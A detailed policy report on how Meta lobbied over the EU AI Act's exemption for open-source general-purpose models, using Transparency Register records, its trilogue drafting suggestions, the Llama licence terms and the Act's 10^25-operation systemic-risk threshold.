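# Meta's lobbying on the EU AI Act and its exemption for open-source models

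## The AI Act, its exemption for open-source models, and the public record of lobbying

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. Since August 2025 it has placed duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms can build into their own products. It waives some of those duties for models under a free and open-source licence. Meta, the American company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, lobbied for such a waiver while the EU institutions negotiated the law. It publicly criticised the resulting rules and, in July 2025, refused to sign the code of practice that accompanies them.

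Most of Meta's large American rivals had little to gain from an exemption for open models, because OpenAI and Anthropic sold access to their main models without releasing them, and Google did the same with its flagship Gemini models. From 2023, Meta released its Llama language models with open weights, meaning that outsiders could download the trained parameters, under a licence that Meta wrote itself. An exemption wide enough to cover Llama would spare Meta paperwork that its closed competitors still had to do. The French developer Mistral, which also published weights, had a similar interest. Publishing weights also makes some duties harder to carry out, because a company cannot easily see what others build with their copies or recall a flawed model. Meta's critics deny that the Llama licence is open source, so whether the exemption covers Llama depends largely on the exact wording of the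 law.

### What the Act asks of model providers

The Act regulates both AI systems, which are applications such as a medical chatbot or a recruitment tool, and the trained models underneath them. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 covered only systems, as the French open-source consultancy inno3 notes in *Open Source and AI*. The rules for general-purpose models came later in the negotiations. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, settled its position in December 2022, Parliament followed in June 2023, and the two reached a provisional deal on 9 December 2023 (Kazeeva 2026, *Perspectives for Open Source AI*). The law entered into force on 1 August 2024.

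For systems, the Act works by level of risk. It bans a few practices outright, puts heavy requirements on "high-risk" uses such as employment and law enforcement, requires some systems to disclose that they are AI, and leaves the rest mostly alone. For general-purpose models there is a separate chapter. The current wording of its main duties is in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a consolidated text dated 27 July 2026. A provider must:

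- write technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request;
- supply information to companies that want to build the model into their own systems, so that they understand its capabilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rightsholders who have opted out of text and data mining;
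- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training.

The documentation for the authorities is the most demanding of these. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must cover the model's architecture, its training process and data, the computing resources used and its energy consumption. The documentation for downstream companies is more practical, covering details such as input and output formats and integration requirements. A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it whom regulators can contact.

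Providers can follow the voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Those that decline to sign it, as Meta has, must still meet all the obligations in Article 53 and show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

### Two exemptions that are easy to confuse

Article 2(12) excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless they are high-risk, fall under the bans in Article 5 or are subject to the transparency duties towards users in Article 50. The paragraph remains in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act as amended in July 2026. The exemption does very little because, as inno3 points out, the exceptions leave only minimal-risk systems, which had no specific obligations to begin with. inno3 therefore reads the paragraph as mostly a political statement. That is slightly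 too strong, since the exemption also removes a light duty under Article 4, which asks providers and deployers of any AI system to support their staff's AI literacy. Kazeeva likewise finds the exemption very limited in scope, and objects that the Act never defines open-source AI systems precisely, which rewards developers for releasing "openish" ones.

Article 53(2), which covers models, is the provision that mattered for a company in Meta's position. It removes the duties to provide documentation to authorities and to downstream companies. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the model's parameters, including the weights, and information on its architecture and use. Article 54(6) removes the duty to appoint an EU representative on the same licensing condition.

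Developers of open models must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The split is fairly intuitive, because regulators and downstream firms can learn much of what the documentation would have told them from a model's published weights and architecture description, but the weights reveal almost nothing about which books or websites went into training. An open model under Article 53(2) therefore stays inside the Act with fewer duties, whereas an open system under Article 2(12) is outside it. Even the specialists at inno3, who warn that the two are often confused, attach the copyright and training-summary duties to the exclusion of *systems* in their list of key takeaways.

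Article 25(4) also exempts suppliers of open-source tools and components from signing a detailed cooperation agreement with makers of high-risk systems. This exemption expressly excludes general-purpose models, so it does not cover Llama.

Two further conditions, on monetisation and licence terms, narrow the exemption for models. The Commission's FAQ requires that the licence allow access, use, modification and distribution "without monetisation". Those words come from recital 103, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, and from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July, but do not appear in Article 53(2). On inno3's reading of the guidelines, posting a model on a public repository does not count as monetising it, but a provider that builds a business around the model, for instance through paid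 hosting or a paid interface, may lose the exemption. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a licence does not qualify if it restricts users to research or non-commercial work, or sets a threshold on the number of users. It may require users to credit the developer and may include proportionate, non-discriminatory safeguards against high-risk uses. The guidelines do not bind anyone outside the Commission, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a provider could contest the guidelines on either condition.

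The exemption also excludes models with systemic risk, the Act's label for the most capable models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. If the argument fails, the provider must meet all the ordinary obligations, however open the licence. It must also test the model adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

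The Commission's guidelines also give a lower bound. A model that can generate language, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose once its training exceeds 10^23 operations. The exemption matters almost only for models between this threshold and the upper one of 10^25, because smaller open models usually have no obligations under this chapter and larger ones have all of them. inno3 names Meta among roughly a dozen providers worldwide that have passed 10^25, so the licence may not matter at all for Meta's largest models.

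### When the duties and the penalties begin

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models that were on the EU market before that day, including older Llama models, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a set of changes to its digital laws that the Commission had proposed in November 2025. The amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postpones the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. It does not change the start date of the rules for general-purpose models, the open-source exemption in Article 53(2) or the threshold in Article 51. Kazeeva writes that the amendment moved the deadlines for most of the Act to 2027 and 2028, which could mislead readers into thinking that the rules for models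 were also delayed.

For the first year, the Commission could not punish providers that ignored the rules. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office, the Commission department in charge, can now request information, demand access to a model for testing and order a provider to reduce risks. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or have a model withdrawn from the market. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as the preferred first step, with formal powers reserved for cases where talks are not enough. The office has only 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to Soares's *Brussels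 Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

### How the EU records lobbying

Companies that try to shape a law like the AI Act leave a limited public record. Most of it starts in the Transparency Register, a database in which organisations that lobby the EU institutions describe themselves. Kergueno (2026), in *Who really has the EU's ear?*, counted 17,269 entries in April 2026. Companies and business associations made up 47% of them and non-governmental organisations 27%. The register is growing quickly, with 4,112 new entries in 2025, largely because the Commission and Parliament now require registration for more kinds of contact.

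Reporting on Meta and its rivals often uses three measures from these records. A *declared cost* is an organisation's own estimate of what it spent in a year on lobbying the EU, including staff, offices and outside consultants. Companies usually give it as a range. A *full-time equivalent* is the working time of one full-time lobbyist, so a firm with two people who lobby full-time and four who spend half their hours on it has six lobbyists but four full-time equivalents. A *high-level meeting* is one with a European commissioner, a member of a commissioner's private office (the "cabinet") or a director-general, the civil servant who heads a Commission department.

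Two websites make this material easier to use. LobbyFacts, a project of the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, republishes register entries and keeps the older versions, so readers can follow a company's declared costs over several years. Integrity Watch EU dates from 2014 and belongs to the Brussels office of the anti-corruption group Transparency International. It combines the register with the Commission's published meetings and has separate sections on the meetings and outside incomes of members of the European Parliament (MEPs). These groups all campaign for tighter lobbying rules, but the underlying data come from lobbyists and officials, and Integrity Watch EU takes no responsibility for their accuracy.

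Until December 2024, only senior Commission officials had to publish their meetings. The Commission then extended the duty to all its managers, about 1,100 more officials according to *New data, more corporate access?* (Kergueno, 2025). Integrity Watch EU recorded 5,813 meetings in roughly the first four months of the new Commission, against 2,183 in a similar stretch of the previous term. Much of that increase must come from the new rule. If Meta's count rises after December 2024, part of the rise may likewise consist of meetings that would earlier have gone unpublished. A fair comparison across that date has to include only the senior officials whom both sets of rules cover. Integrity Watch EU also counts a meeting once for every organisation present, so a round table with ten companies adds ten to the total.

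The spending is even harder to interpret, because an organisation declares one cost for all its EU lobbying and does not divide it by law. Meta's declared cost covers the AI Act as well as the EU's rules on privacy, online content and competition, which also affected the company in those years. Nobody outside Meta can work out what share went on AI, let alone on open-source models.

Descriptions of meetings help only a little. The subject line is usually a few words long, and in 2024 the Commission stopped sorting its meetings by topic, so researchers now have to search for terms such as "AI Act" and will miss any meeting that an official described more loosely. Newer Commission rules also require officials to publish minutes, but they came a year after the institutions had finished negotiating the AI Act.

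Parliament's records are patchier. Porche (2025), in *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in*, explains that formerly only MEPs with a leading role on a file, such as a committee chair or the rapporteur who steers a bill through Parliament, had to publish their meetings. Those rules applied for most of Parliament's work on the AI Act. All MEPs and their assistants must now publish their meetings, but 88 MEPs had not declared any after almost a year of the current term, and "exchange of views" was among the most common subjects listed. For around half of all meetings, the MEP's office typed in a name instead of picking one from the register, so researchers have to guess which spellings refer to the same company and cannot reliably connect a meeting with that company's declared budget. MEPs may also still meet unregistered lobbyists, and informal encounters do not have to be recorded anywhere.

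Integrity Watch EU has no section for national governments, even though their ministers decide on EU laws in the Council and their diplomats negotiate the text. A company could have influenced the AI Act by lobbying in Paris or Berlin without adding a meeting to these counts. The counts could also overstate a company's influence. Kergueno cautions that access to officials is not the same as an effect on legislation, and a company may have met officials many times because they kept rejecting what it asked for.

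## 2021 to early 2024: Meta's lobbying while the law was written

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for AI models, so Meta had little reason to lobby on them at first. For the period from that proposal to the end of 2022, LobbyFacts' *Meta Platforms Ireland Limited and its various subsidiaries*, a copy of the company's Transparency Register entry from spring 2024, lists only two high-level Commission meetings whose subject mentions AI. One, in October 2021, was about AI research in Europe. The other, in June 2022, also covered two other digital laws and the financing of telecoms networks.

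### Parliament's draft brings in open models

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when the Council was about to settle its position and Parliament was still working on its own. In December the Council decided to apply some of the requirements for high-risk systems to "general-purpose AI systems" and left the details to the Commission. The two MEPs in charge of the Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, went further in March 2023 and proposed to class as high-risk any system that could write complex text without human oversight.

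Lobbyists responded quickly. *Byte by byte*, an investigation that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory published shortly before the negotiations ended, counted 67 meetings on AI between MEPs and outside groups that March, more than in any other month of the year. Parliament then dropped the blanket high-risk label and wrote lighter duties for "foundation models", the drafts' name for the main general-purpose models. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes this retreat to the lobbying. It may be right, but some MEPs had their own objections to the first version. The German conservative Axel Voss said that it would cover many activities that carried no risk.

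Article 28b of Parliament's draft contained the new duties. Providers of foundation models would have had to show regulators how they dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. According to the law firm Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI*, they would also have had to ensure adequate performance, predictability and cybersecurity throughout development, and to register each model in an EU database. *It's not easy being green*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, quotes a duty to design models to use less energy and to let providers measure and log that use. Developers of generative models would have had to disclose that content was machine-generated and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

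The draft that Parliament adopted in June 2023 had an exemption for open-source AI, but it expressly excluded foundation models. *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?*, by Open Future, a European think tank that promotes open-source software and open data, pointed this out. *Open-source provisions for large models in the AI Act* (Law and Krier, 2023) likewise quotes Article 28b as covering models under free and open-source licences. Under this text, Meta would have had the same obligations for Llama as OpenAI for its closed models. A month after Parliament adopted the draft, Meta released Llama 2, the first version that businesses could use commercially.

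### Meta's register entry for 2023

Meta declared lobbying costs of between €9 million and €10 million for 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory put the whole tech sector's EU lobbying spending at €113 million a year, up from €97 million in 2021, so Meta accounted for roughly a twelfth of the total. The AI Act comes first in the declaration's list of laws that Meta sought to influence, followed by dozens of others on subjects including batteries, crypto-assets and child protection.

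The entry lists 41 lobbyists. Ten worked on EU lobbying full-time, three for 75% of their hours, four for half, twelve for a quarter and twelve for a tenth. Together that makes 18.45 full-time equivalents, less than half the headcount. The staff figures are for Meta's 2022 financial year, although the costs beside them are for 2023. They exclude employees who spent 5% of their time or less on lobbying, so a senior executive who flew in for one meeting with a commissioner would probably not appear.

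Meta also hired 14 outside firms. The largest contract, with Trilligent Belgium, cost between €400,000 and €499,999, while Flint Europe and Fourtold each received between €200,000 and €299,999. The 14 ranges add up to between about €1.2 million and €1.9 million, so most of the declared spending went on Meta's own operation.

Meta could also benefit from lobbying by groups it belonged to or sponsored. The company lists nearly 60 memberships and sponsorships, including BusinessEurope, the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU and the tech associations DigitalEurope and CCIA. It also belonged to the main digital industry associations of Germany, France and Italy (Bitkom, Numeum and Anitec-Assinform), the three countries whose governments would resist the rules on foundation models. Membership does not show that Meta set these groups' positions on AI, and their other members included companies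 with closed models.

The best-known number in the entry is the 222 high-level Commission meetings since November 2014. It covers almost ten years and every subject on which Meta lobbies. It is probably also a little too high, since several meetings with the same official, on the same day and with the same subject, appear twice. In 2023 there were 20 meetings, and six of them had AI in the subject line:

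| Date in 2023 | Who met Meta | Recorded subject |
|---|---|---|
| 6 June | Three members of Commissioner Thierry Breton's cabinet | Digital Markets Act, AI |
| 7 June | Two members of Executive Vice-President Margrethe Vestager's cabinet | Digital Markets Act, AI |
| 23 June | Breton himself, in San Francisco | Digital Markets Act, Digital Services Act, AI |
| 23 October | Vice-President Věra Jourová, by video | Disinformation, political advertising, AI |
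| 30 November | Anthony Whelan of President Ursula von der Leyen's cabinet | "on AI" |
| 1 December | Werner Stengg, listed under Jourová's cabinet | "Artificial intelligence act" |

The first two meetings took place in the week before Parliament's vote, and the last two in the final days before the decisive negotiating session. Only the record of the 1 December meeting, about a week before the political deal, names the AI Act, and none of the records mentions open source. In January 2024, after the institutions had agreed on the substance of the law but before they had formally adopted it, Meta met Jourová again in Davos, with AI as one of four subjects.

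If Meta discussed the wording of an exemption with the Commission, it could easily have done so with lower-ranking officials, who do much of the drafting and whose meetings the list leaves out.

### Meta among the other lobbyists

Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Companies and trade associations had 84 of them, civil society groups had 12, and academics or research institutes had one. Google had the most, with ten. LobbyFacts lists four for Meta by the end of October, and Meta's last two meetings of the year came too late to be included in the investigation.

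For Parliament, the group counted 277 lobby meetings on artificial intelligence in 2023, of which 185, or two-thirds, were with companies and trade associations, up from 56% between 2019 and 2022. About one in ten was with civil society. The group used data that the website Parltrack had collected from MEPs' published diaries on 12 October 2023. From that year's 12,924 lobby meetings, it selected those whose title or related file mentioned artificial intelligence, in any language, and used public information to sort the lobbyists by type.

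The count excludes all meetings after 12 October, when the hardest bargaining over foundation models took place, as well as meetings that MEPs titled vaguely or did not declare, so 277 is a minimum. These gaps probably distort the two-thirds share less, unless MEPs were much more careful to declare one kind of visitor than another.

Meta was not the leading corporate lobbyist on AI by either count. Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce had by far the most meetings with MEPs, and OpenAI, a newcomer, had seven. As a member of the Chamber, Meta could have benefited from its meetings, but so could the other members. The figures are good evidence that business had far more access than its critics did, but they are of very little use for understanding the open-source exemption, on which the companies had different interests.

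### The 134-page document

A document from September 2023 shows much more clearly what Meta wanted. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained it from the Swedish government under freedom-of-information law, along with papers from Google and Microsoft. In the final negotiations, or trilogues, officials work from a table with one column each for the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's texts and a fourth for the compromise. Meta sent the member states its own 134-page version of this table. In the fourth column, headed "Meta's suggestion", the company reworded dozens of provisions and gave reasons for each change. A government that agreed could have copied the wording into its own position.

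Meta wanted the law to contain no separate duties for foundation models. If the negotiators insisted on such duties, it asked for an exemption for models under open-source "or similarly permissive licences". If they refused the exemption, it proposed a tailored set of duties.

Competitors with no open models to protect shared Meta's first choice. Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", and OpenAI had argued the same. The argument is reasonable up to a point, since the same model can draft holiday brochures and rank job applicants, and only the second use threatens anyone's rights. But if the law placed no duties on the model's developer, a small company that built a recruitment tool on the model would have to answer for the model's flaws without being able to inspect the training data or repair a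 bias in the model itself.

Meta and Google differed on the second choice. Google's October paper on the same question (Google, 2023) proposed that any additional tier of rules should depend on a model's capabilities, whereas Meta's exemption would have depended on the licence. With the words "or similarly permissive" in the law, Meta could have claimed the exemption without winning the argument over whether Llama was open source.

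Nick Clegg, then Meta's president for global affairs, argued in December 2023 that open development lets more people share the benefits of AI, build products and work on safety. Anyone who downloads a model can test it, publish its faults and try to fix them, whereas outsiders can study a closed model only as far as its owner allows. A start-up or a university can adapt an open model without paying for each use or fearing that the supplier will withdraw it. This access also addresses Corporate Europe Observatory's own complaint that a handful of companies were gaining near-monopoly power over advanced AI. Applying the same rules to open and closed models could also lead developers to keep their models closed, because some duties are harder to meet once others hold copies.

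The argument supports some waivers much better than others. Published weights do not reveal the training data or what safety tests the developer ran before release. Openness also helps people with bad intentions, as Creative Commons' *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023) acknowledged while arguing for special treatment of open projects. A company with Meta's resources could also afford paperwork that might well be too much for a volunteer project.

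Meta also objected to disclosure requirements on copyright and environmental impact, arguing that the AI Act was "not the right place to regulate copyright". Google and Microsoft resisted both requirements, although Microsoft asked to narrow the environmental one to energy efficiency.

### How the requests compare with the law

| What Meta asked for | What the Act says |
|---|---|
| No separate duties for foundation models | A separate chapter of binding duties for general-purpose models |
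| An exemption for open-source "or similarly permissive licences" | A waiver of documentation and of the EU representative, only under a free and open-source licence and only for models without systemic risk |
| Failing that, tailored duties | Duties that vary with a model's openness and its systemic risk |
| No copyright rules in the Act | A copyright policy and a public training summary, for open models too |
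| No environmental reporting | Energy consumption in the technical documentation, which exempt open models need not write |

Meta clearly lost on its first choice and won a real but much smaller concession than it wanted on its second. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024), an analysis from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, found that most of the requirements are disclosures to authorities or downstream companies. The exemption mainly removes requirements of this kind, so an open developer below the systemic-risk threshold avoids many of them. But the Act has no equivalent of "similarly permissive", and Meta's largest models were likely to exceed the threshold.

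The third row is harder to score. The Act does vary its duties, but by late 2023 almost everyone in the negotiations wanted some kind of tiering, so the match with Meta's fallback position is weak evidence that Meta influenced the text.

The final law went further on copyright than the draft Meta had objected to. Parliament had asked only for a summary of copyrighted training material. The final text extends the summary to all training content and adds the copyright policy. Stanford CRFM notes that the summary is the only disclosure every provider must make to the public. Creative Commons observed with some concern in *EU AI Act Final Version Appears to Include Promising Changes* (2023) that the copyright rules also apply to models trained outside the EU. Meta therefore could not avoid them by training in the United States.

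Meta got more of what it wanted on environmental rules. The final law dropped the duty to design models for lower energy use and only requires providers to record a model's energy use in documentation for regulators. Google had also objected to the duty and Microsoft had tried to soften it, so its removal is not evidence of Meta's influence in particular.

### Who else wanted an exemption

The idea of exempting open-source AI is older than Llama. Parliament's legal affairs committee proposed excluding open-source AI systems in an opinion of 12 September 2022, according to Open Future's *How will the AI Act deal with open source AI systems*. This was more than two months before ChatGPT came out and about five months before Meta released its first Llama model. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned platform where programmers share code, had been lobbying on the Act since 2021. Its chief executive, Thomas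 Dohmke, told policymakers in Brussels to exempt developers from the law, according to GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* (2023).

The most organised appeal came on 26 July 2023, about six weeks before Meta's document, when GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, Open Future and the research groups EleutherAI and LAION published a joint paper for the trilogue negotiators. The version on EleutherAI's website makes five requests: a clear definition of AI components, protection for developers who collaborate in public repositories, an AI Office that works with the open-source community, room for limited testing in real-world conditions, and "proportional requirements" for foundation models that treat open-source development separately. Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023) presents the last request as a balance between safeguards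 and the value of open development. All foundation models would have some basic duties, and the rest would apply only to models that a provider made available on the market.

These groups asked for less than Meta did. Creative Commons wrote that open development should not make AI fully exempt from the Act. The final law keeps some duties for every model and waives others, which makes its structure closer to these groups' proposal than to Meta's second choice. In October the Commission suggested a compromise with two tiers of duties, and Open Future wrote in *Commission proposes a "two tier compromise solution" for foundation models* (2023) that it resembled the July paper. Open Future had co-written that paper, so it had an interest in seeing a resemblance, and others were also proposing tiers.

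Even Meta's broader wording resembled a proposal from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla's paper *The AI Act and Foundation Models* asked negotiators to take account of free and open-source licences "as well as other permissive licenses". Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models* proposed amendments to protect independent developers, though the British start-up accepted robust oversight of models that companies released commercially. Law and Krier, who both worked at Google DeepMind, also called for separate treatment of open-source models.

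The French, German and Italian governments had their own reasons to oppose strict rules. France hoped that Mistral would become a European rival to OpenAI, and Germany had its own AI company, Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and an adviser to Mistral, wrote that Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. In the autumn the three governments reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over their position. An exemption for open models could help to win France's support, since Mistral had an interest in one.

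Meta may still have contributed to this. Mistral's founders had worked for Meta and Google, and both companies had representatives on a new French government committee on AI, together with Cédric O and Mistral's Arthur Mensch. But France could have seen without Meta's help that an exemption would suit Mistral. Meta's influence in Paris cannot be distinguished from Mistral's using public records, because the EU's registers do not cover lobbying there.

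On 28 November 2023 the Spanish presidency, which chaired the Council's work, circulated a compromise to the member states. The note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), contains draft duties for all general-purpose models and no exemption for open ones. The closest provision spares providers from giving downstream companies information that is "already widely available". But the presidency separately asked governments whether they could accept an exemption for "open source AI models which do not pose a systemic risk".

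So the exemption had already been proposed before Meta met von der Leyen's adviser on 30 November and Stengg the next day. Those meetings could have helped to get it adopted, but they cannot have been the source of the idea. It is unclear from the note who had asked for it. Meta had sent governments its own wording more than two months earlier, which is probably the best argument for giving the company some credit, because the governments now had to decide. But Parliament's draft already exempted open-source components, and extending that exemption to models was an obvious compromise.

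Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), citing the news site Euractiv, reported that by 7 December the negotiators had provisionally agreed to exempt open-source models from most of the obligations. They had also lowered the computing threshold for systemic risk from the presidency's 10^26 operations to 10^25. A developer of very large open models would have wanted a higher threshold, because lowering it takes more of those models out of the exemption.

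Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance on 5 December, the day before the last round of talks began. According to PYMNTS's *Europe's AI Legislation Exempts Open-Source Models*, the alliance was meant to promote open-source AI, and its members included NASA, CERN, Intel, Oracle and the Linux Foundation. The launch showed that Meta had respectable allies, but it came a week after the presidency had put the exemption to governments, so it can't explain how the exemption got into the draft.

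Meta has itself claimed some influence on the Act, though not on the exemption for open models. Meta's *Open Loop EU AI Act program* describes a project in which the company tried out draft rules with the Maltese digital authority and the Estonian government. It reports that the Act adopted many of the project's recommendations on clearer definitions, guidance, risk-based obligations and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings for testing AI.

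## 2024 to July 2025: the dispute over Llama and the refusal to sign the code of practice

Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, and Meta spent much of that year complaining publicly about how Europe regulates AI. Most of the complaints were about another law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how companies may use personal data. Meta wanted to train its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and European privacy regulators had made it pause the plan.

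### A campaign mostly about privacy law

Meta announced the training plan in May 2024 and, by its own account, sent EU users more than 2 billion notifications that offered an opt-out. The order to pause came in June. On 17 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Meta would withhold its next multimodal Llama model, and later ones, from customers in the EU. Multimodal models work with images, audio or video as well as text. Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", but according to Axios the obstacle was the GDPR, not the AI Act.

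Meta's release plans mostly support the view that privacy rules, rather than the AI Act, kept its multimodal model out of the EU. The company went ahead there with a larger, text-only Llama model, the one that faces the heaviest duties under the AI Act. It also planned to launch the multimodal model in Britain, which has nearly the same privacy law as the EU but no AI Act. On its own, the British launch could suggest that the AI Act was the problem, but Meta said British regulators had created less uncertainty about the privacy rules.

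In August, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Daniel Ek, the head of the music service Spotify, jointly published *Mark Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek on Why Europe Should Embrace Open-Source AI* (2024). They used the GDPR as their main example and complained that privacy regulators could not agree on how to apply it. Only one passage seems aimed at the AI Act, a warning against "pre-emptive regulation of theoretical harms for nascent technologies such as open-source AI". They did not name the Act, ask for a change to it or mention that it already had an exemption for open-source models.

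An open letter followed on 19 September. Meta coordinated it, according to Ericsson's *Open letter* (2024), and the signatories included Ericsson and Spotify. They warned that Europe would miss out on open models and multimodal models, both of which Meta was developing, but their only concrete request was for quick and consistent decisions "under EU data regulations". *Spotify, Meta and others blast EU's decision-making on AI and data privacy* (2024), an AFP report in Fortune, also described the letter as an appeal to privacy regulators.

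Scott Wallsten of the Technology Policy Institute, an American think tank, found the letter vague. He told GZERO Media (*Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws*) that Meta was the only big name in AI to sign it, and that Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not. But the complaint had some substance. Nick Reiners, an analyst at Eurasia Group, explained that the GDPR takes no clear view on collecting data from websites, so national authorities had reached different conclusions. Meta was not lobbying for the open-source exemption here, although it presented open models as the worst affected.

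### Is Llama open source under the Act?

Zuckerberg and Ek described open-source AI as "models whose weights are released publicly with a permissive licence". Their description resembles the "similarly permissive licences" that Meta had wanted the law to exempt in 2023, and is looser than the Act's requirements. Meta is more guarded on its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* page, where it answers the question of whether Llama is open source by saying that it uses a "bespoke commercial license", which allows broad commercial use and redistribution but includes protections against misuse.

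One theory is that Meta calls Llama open source partly to benefit from the Act. Willison (2025), in *Maybe Meta's Llama claims to be open source*, found this credible because the Act does not rely on the non-profit Open Source Initiative's stricter definition. Willison is a programmer, not a lawyer, and used an AI model to search the law. He added a reader's objection that Meta was already misusing the term in 2017, when it wrote a custom licence for its React programming tools. Meta's habit is therefore older than the Act, though the exemption may have given it another reason to continue.

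Several terms of the Llama licence conflict, or may conflict, with the guidelines that the European Commission (2025) published on 18 July 2025.

Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), a company needs a separate licence, which Meta may refuse at its sole discretion, if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* has the same clause. Very few companies are that large, but the European Commission rejects user thresholds with no exception for high ones, and its example of a disqualifying term matches Meta's clause almost exactly. The clause looks more like a way to stop Meta's biggest competitors from using Llama for free than a protection against misuse, because a company's size is a poor guide to whether it will use a model dangerously.

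Developers often train a new model on text generated by an existing one. Meta explains that the licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 prohibited this, but since Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, developers may do it if they give credit. Anyone who distributes the resulting model must put "Llama" at the start of its name. The Commission allows licences to require credit, so this term might be acceptable, although naming a product after Meta's goes well beyond an ordinary credit line.

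The exclusion of Europeans is the hardest term to defend. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the rights to any multimodal Llama 4 model from people domiciled in the EU and companies based there. Both Llama 4 models that Meta released, Scout and Maverick, are multimodal, according to the technical summary *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026). Europeans may still use finished products that contain the models. Companies based elsewhere may sell such products in the EU and may even have staff in an EU office develop them, while their EU-based competitors cannot build on Llama 4.

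The Commission allows developers to check who their users are for safety reasons, as long as they do not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. Even if a court set the guidelines aside, Meta would struggle to show that a licence closed to EU companies allows the "access" that Article 53(2) requires. Some of its other restrictions are easier to justify. Meta bans the use of Llama to run critical infrastructure such as an electricity grid, and this ban could count as a proportionate safety restriction, which the Commission permits.

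### The MEPs' letter of April 2025

Three months before the guidelines came out, 31 MEPs had asked the Commission to clarify that licences like Meta's are not open source under the Act. They included Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two negotiators on the law, and Axel Voss, the conservative who had objected that an early draft covered too much. In *Mislabelling of Open Source AI*, Sippel, Gregorová, Ruotolo and colleagues (2025) wrote that AI under such licences is "only free and open until a business wants to compete with them".

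They wrongly described the licence as prohibiting the use of Llama to train other AI systems. Meta had dropped that ban nine months earlier, and the Llama 4 licence, which had taken effect five days before they wrote, did not restore it. The mistake may come from the blog post they cited, which was about Llama 2.

The MEPs also wrote that anyone who builds a highly successful system on Llama must negotiate a special licence, but the clause counts users only at the time Meta releases a version. A start-up that later grew past 700 million users could keep using that version, although it would need permission for the next one. The MEPs did not mention the exclusion of EU companies, which would have been their best argument.

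Sippel and colleagues also described the exemption for AI *systems*, but Llama is a model and falls under the narrower exemption in Article 53(2). They complained that companies withhold code and training data, but that provision does not require developers to publish their training data, and the Commission did not add such a requirement in July. The Commission did give the MEPs what they wanted on user thresholds, though it is unclear whether their letter influenced that decision.

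### The computing threshold

Even an ideal licence would not exempt a model with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations. For dense language models, which use all their parameters on every piece of text, the European Commission offers a simple estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a model learns from. The 6 reflects roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and another four to work out how the parameters should change. Meta's own paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens for the largest version of Llama 3.1:

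6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is nearly four times the threshold. With the same number of tokens, the two smaller versions come out below it:

| Llama 3.1 version | Estimated training operations | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 405 billion parameters | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 times |
| 70 billion parameters | 6.6 × 10^24 | about two-thirds |
| 8 billion parameters | 7.5 × 10^23 | about 7% |

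The Commission allows a 30% error in such estimates, which would not be enough to move any of the three models across the threshold.

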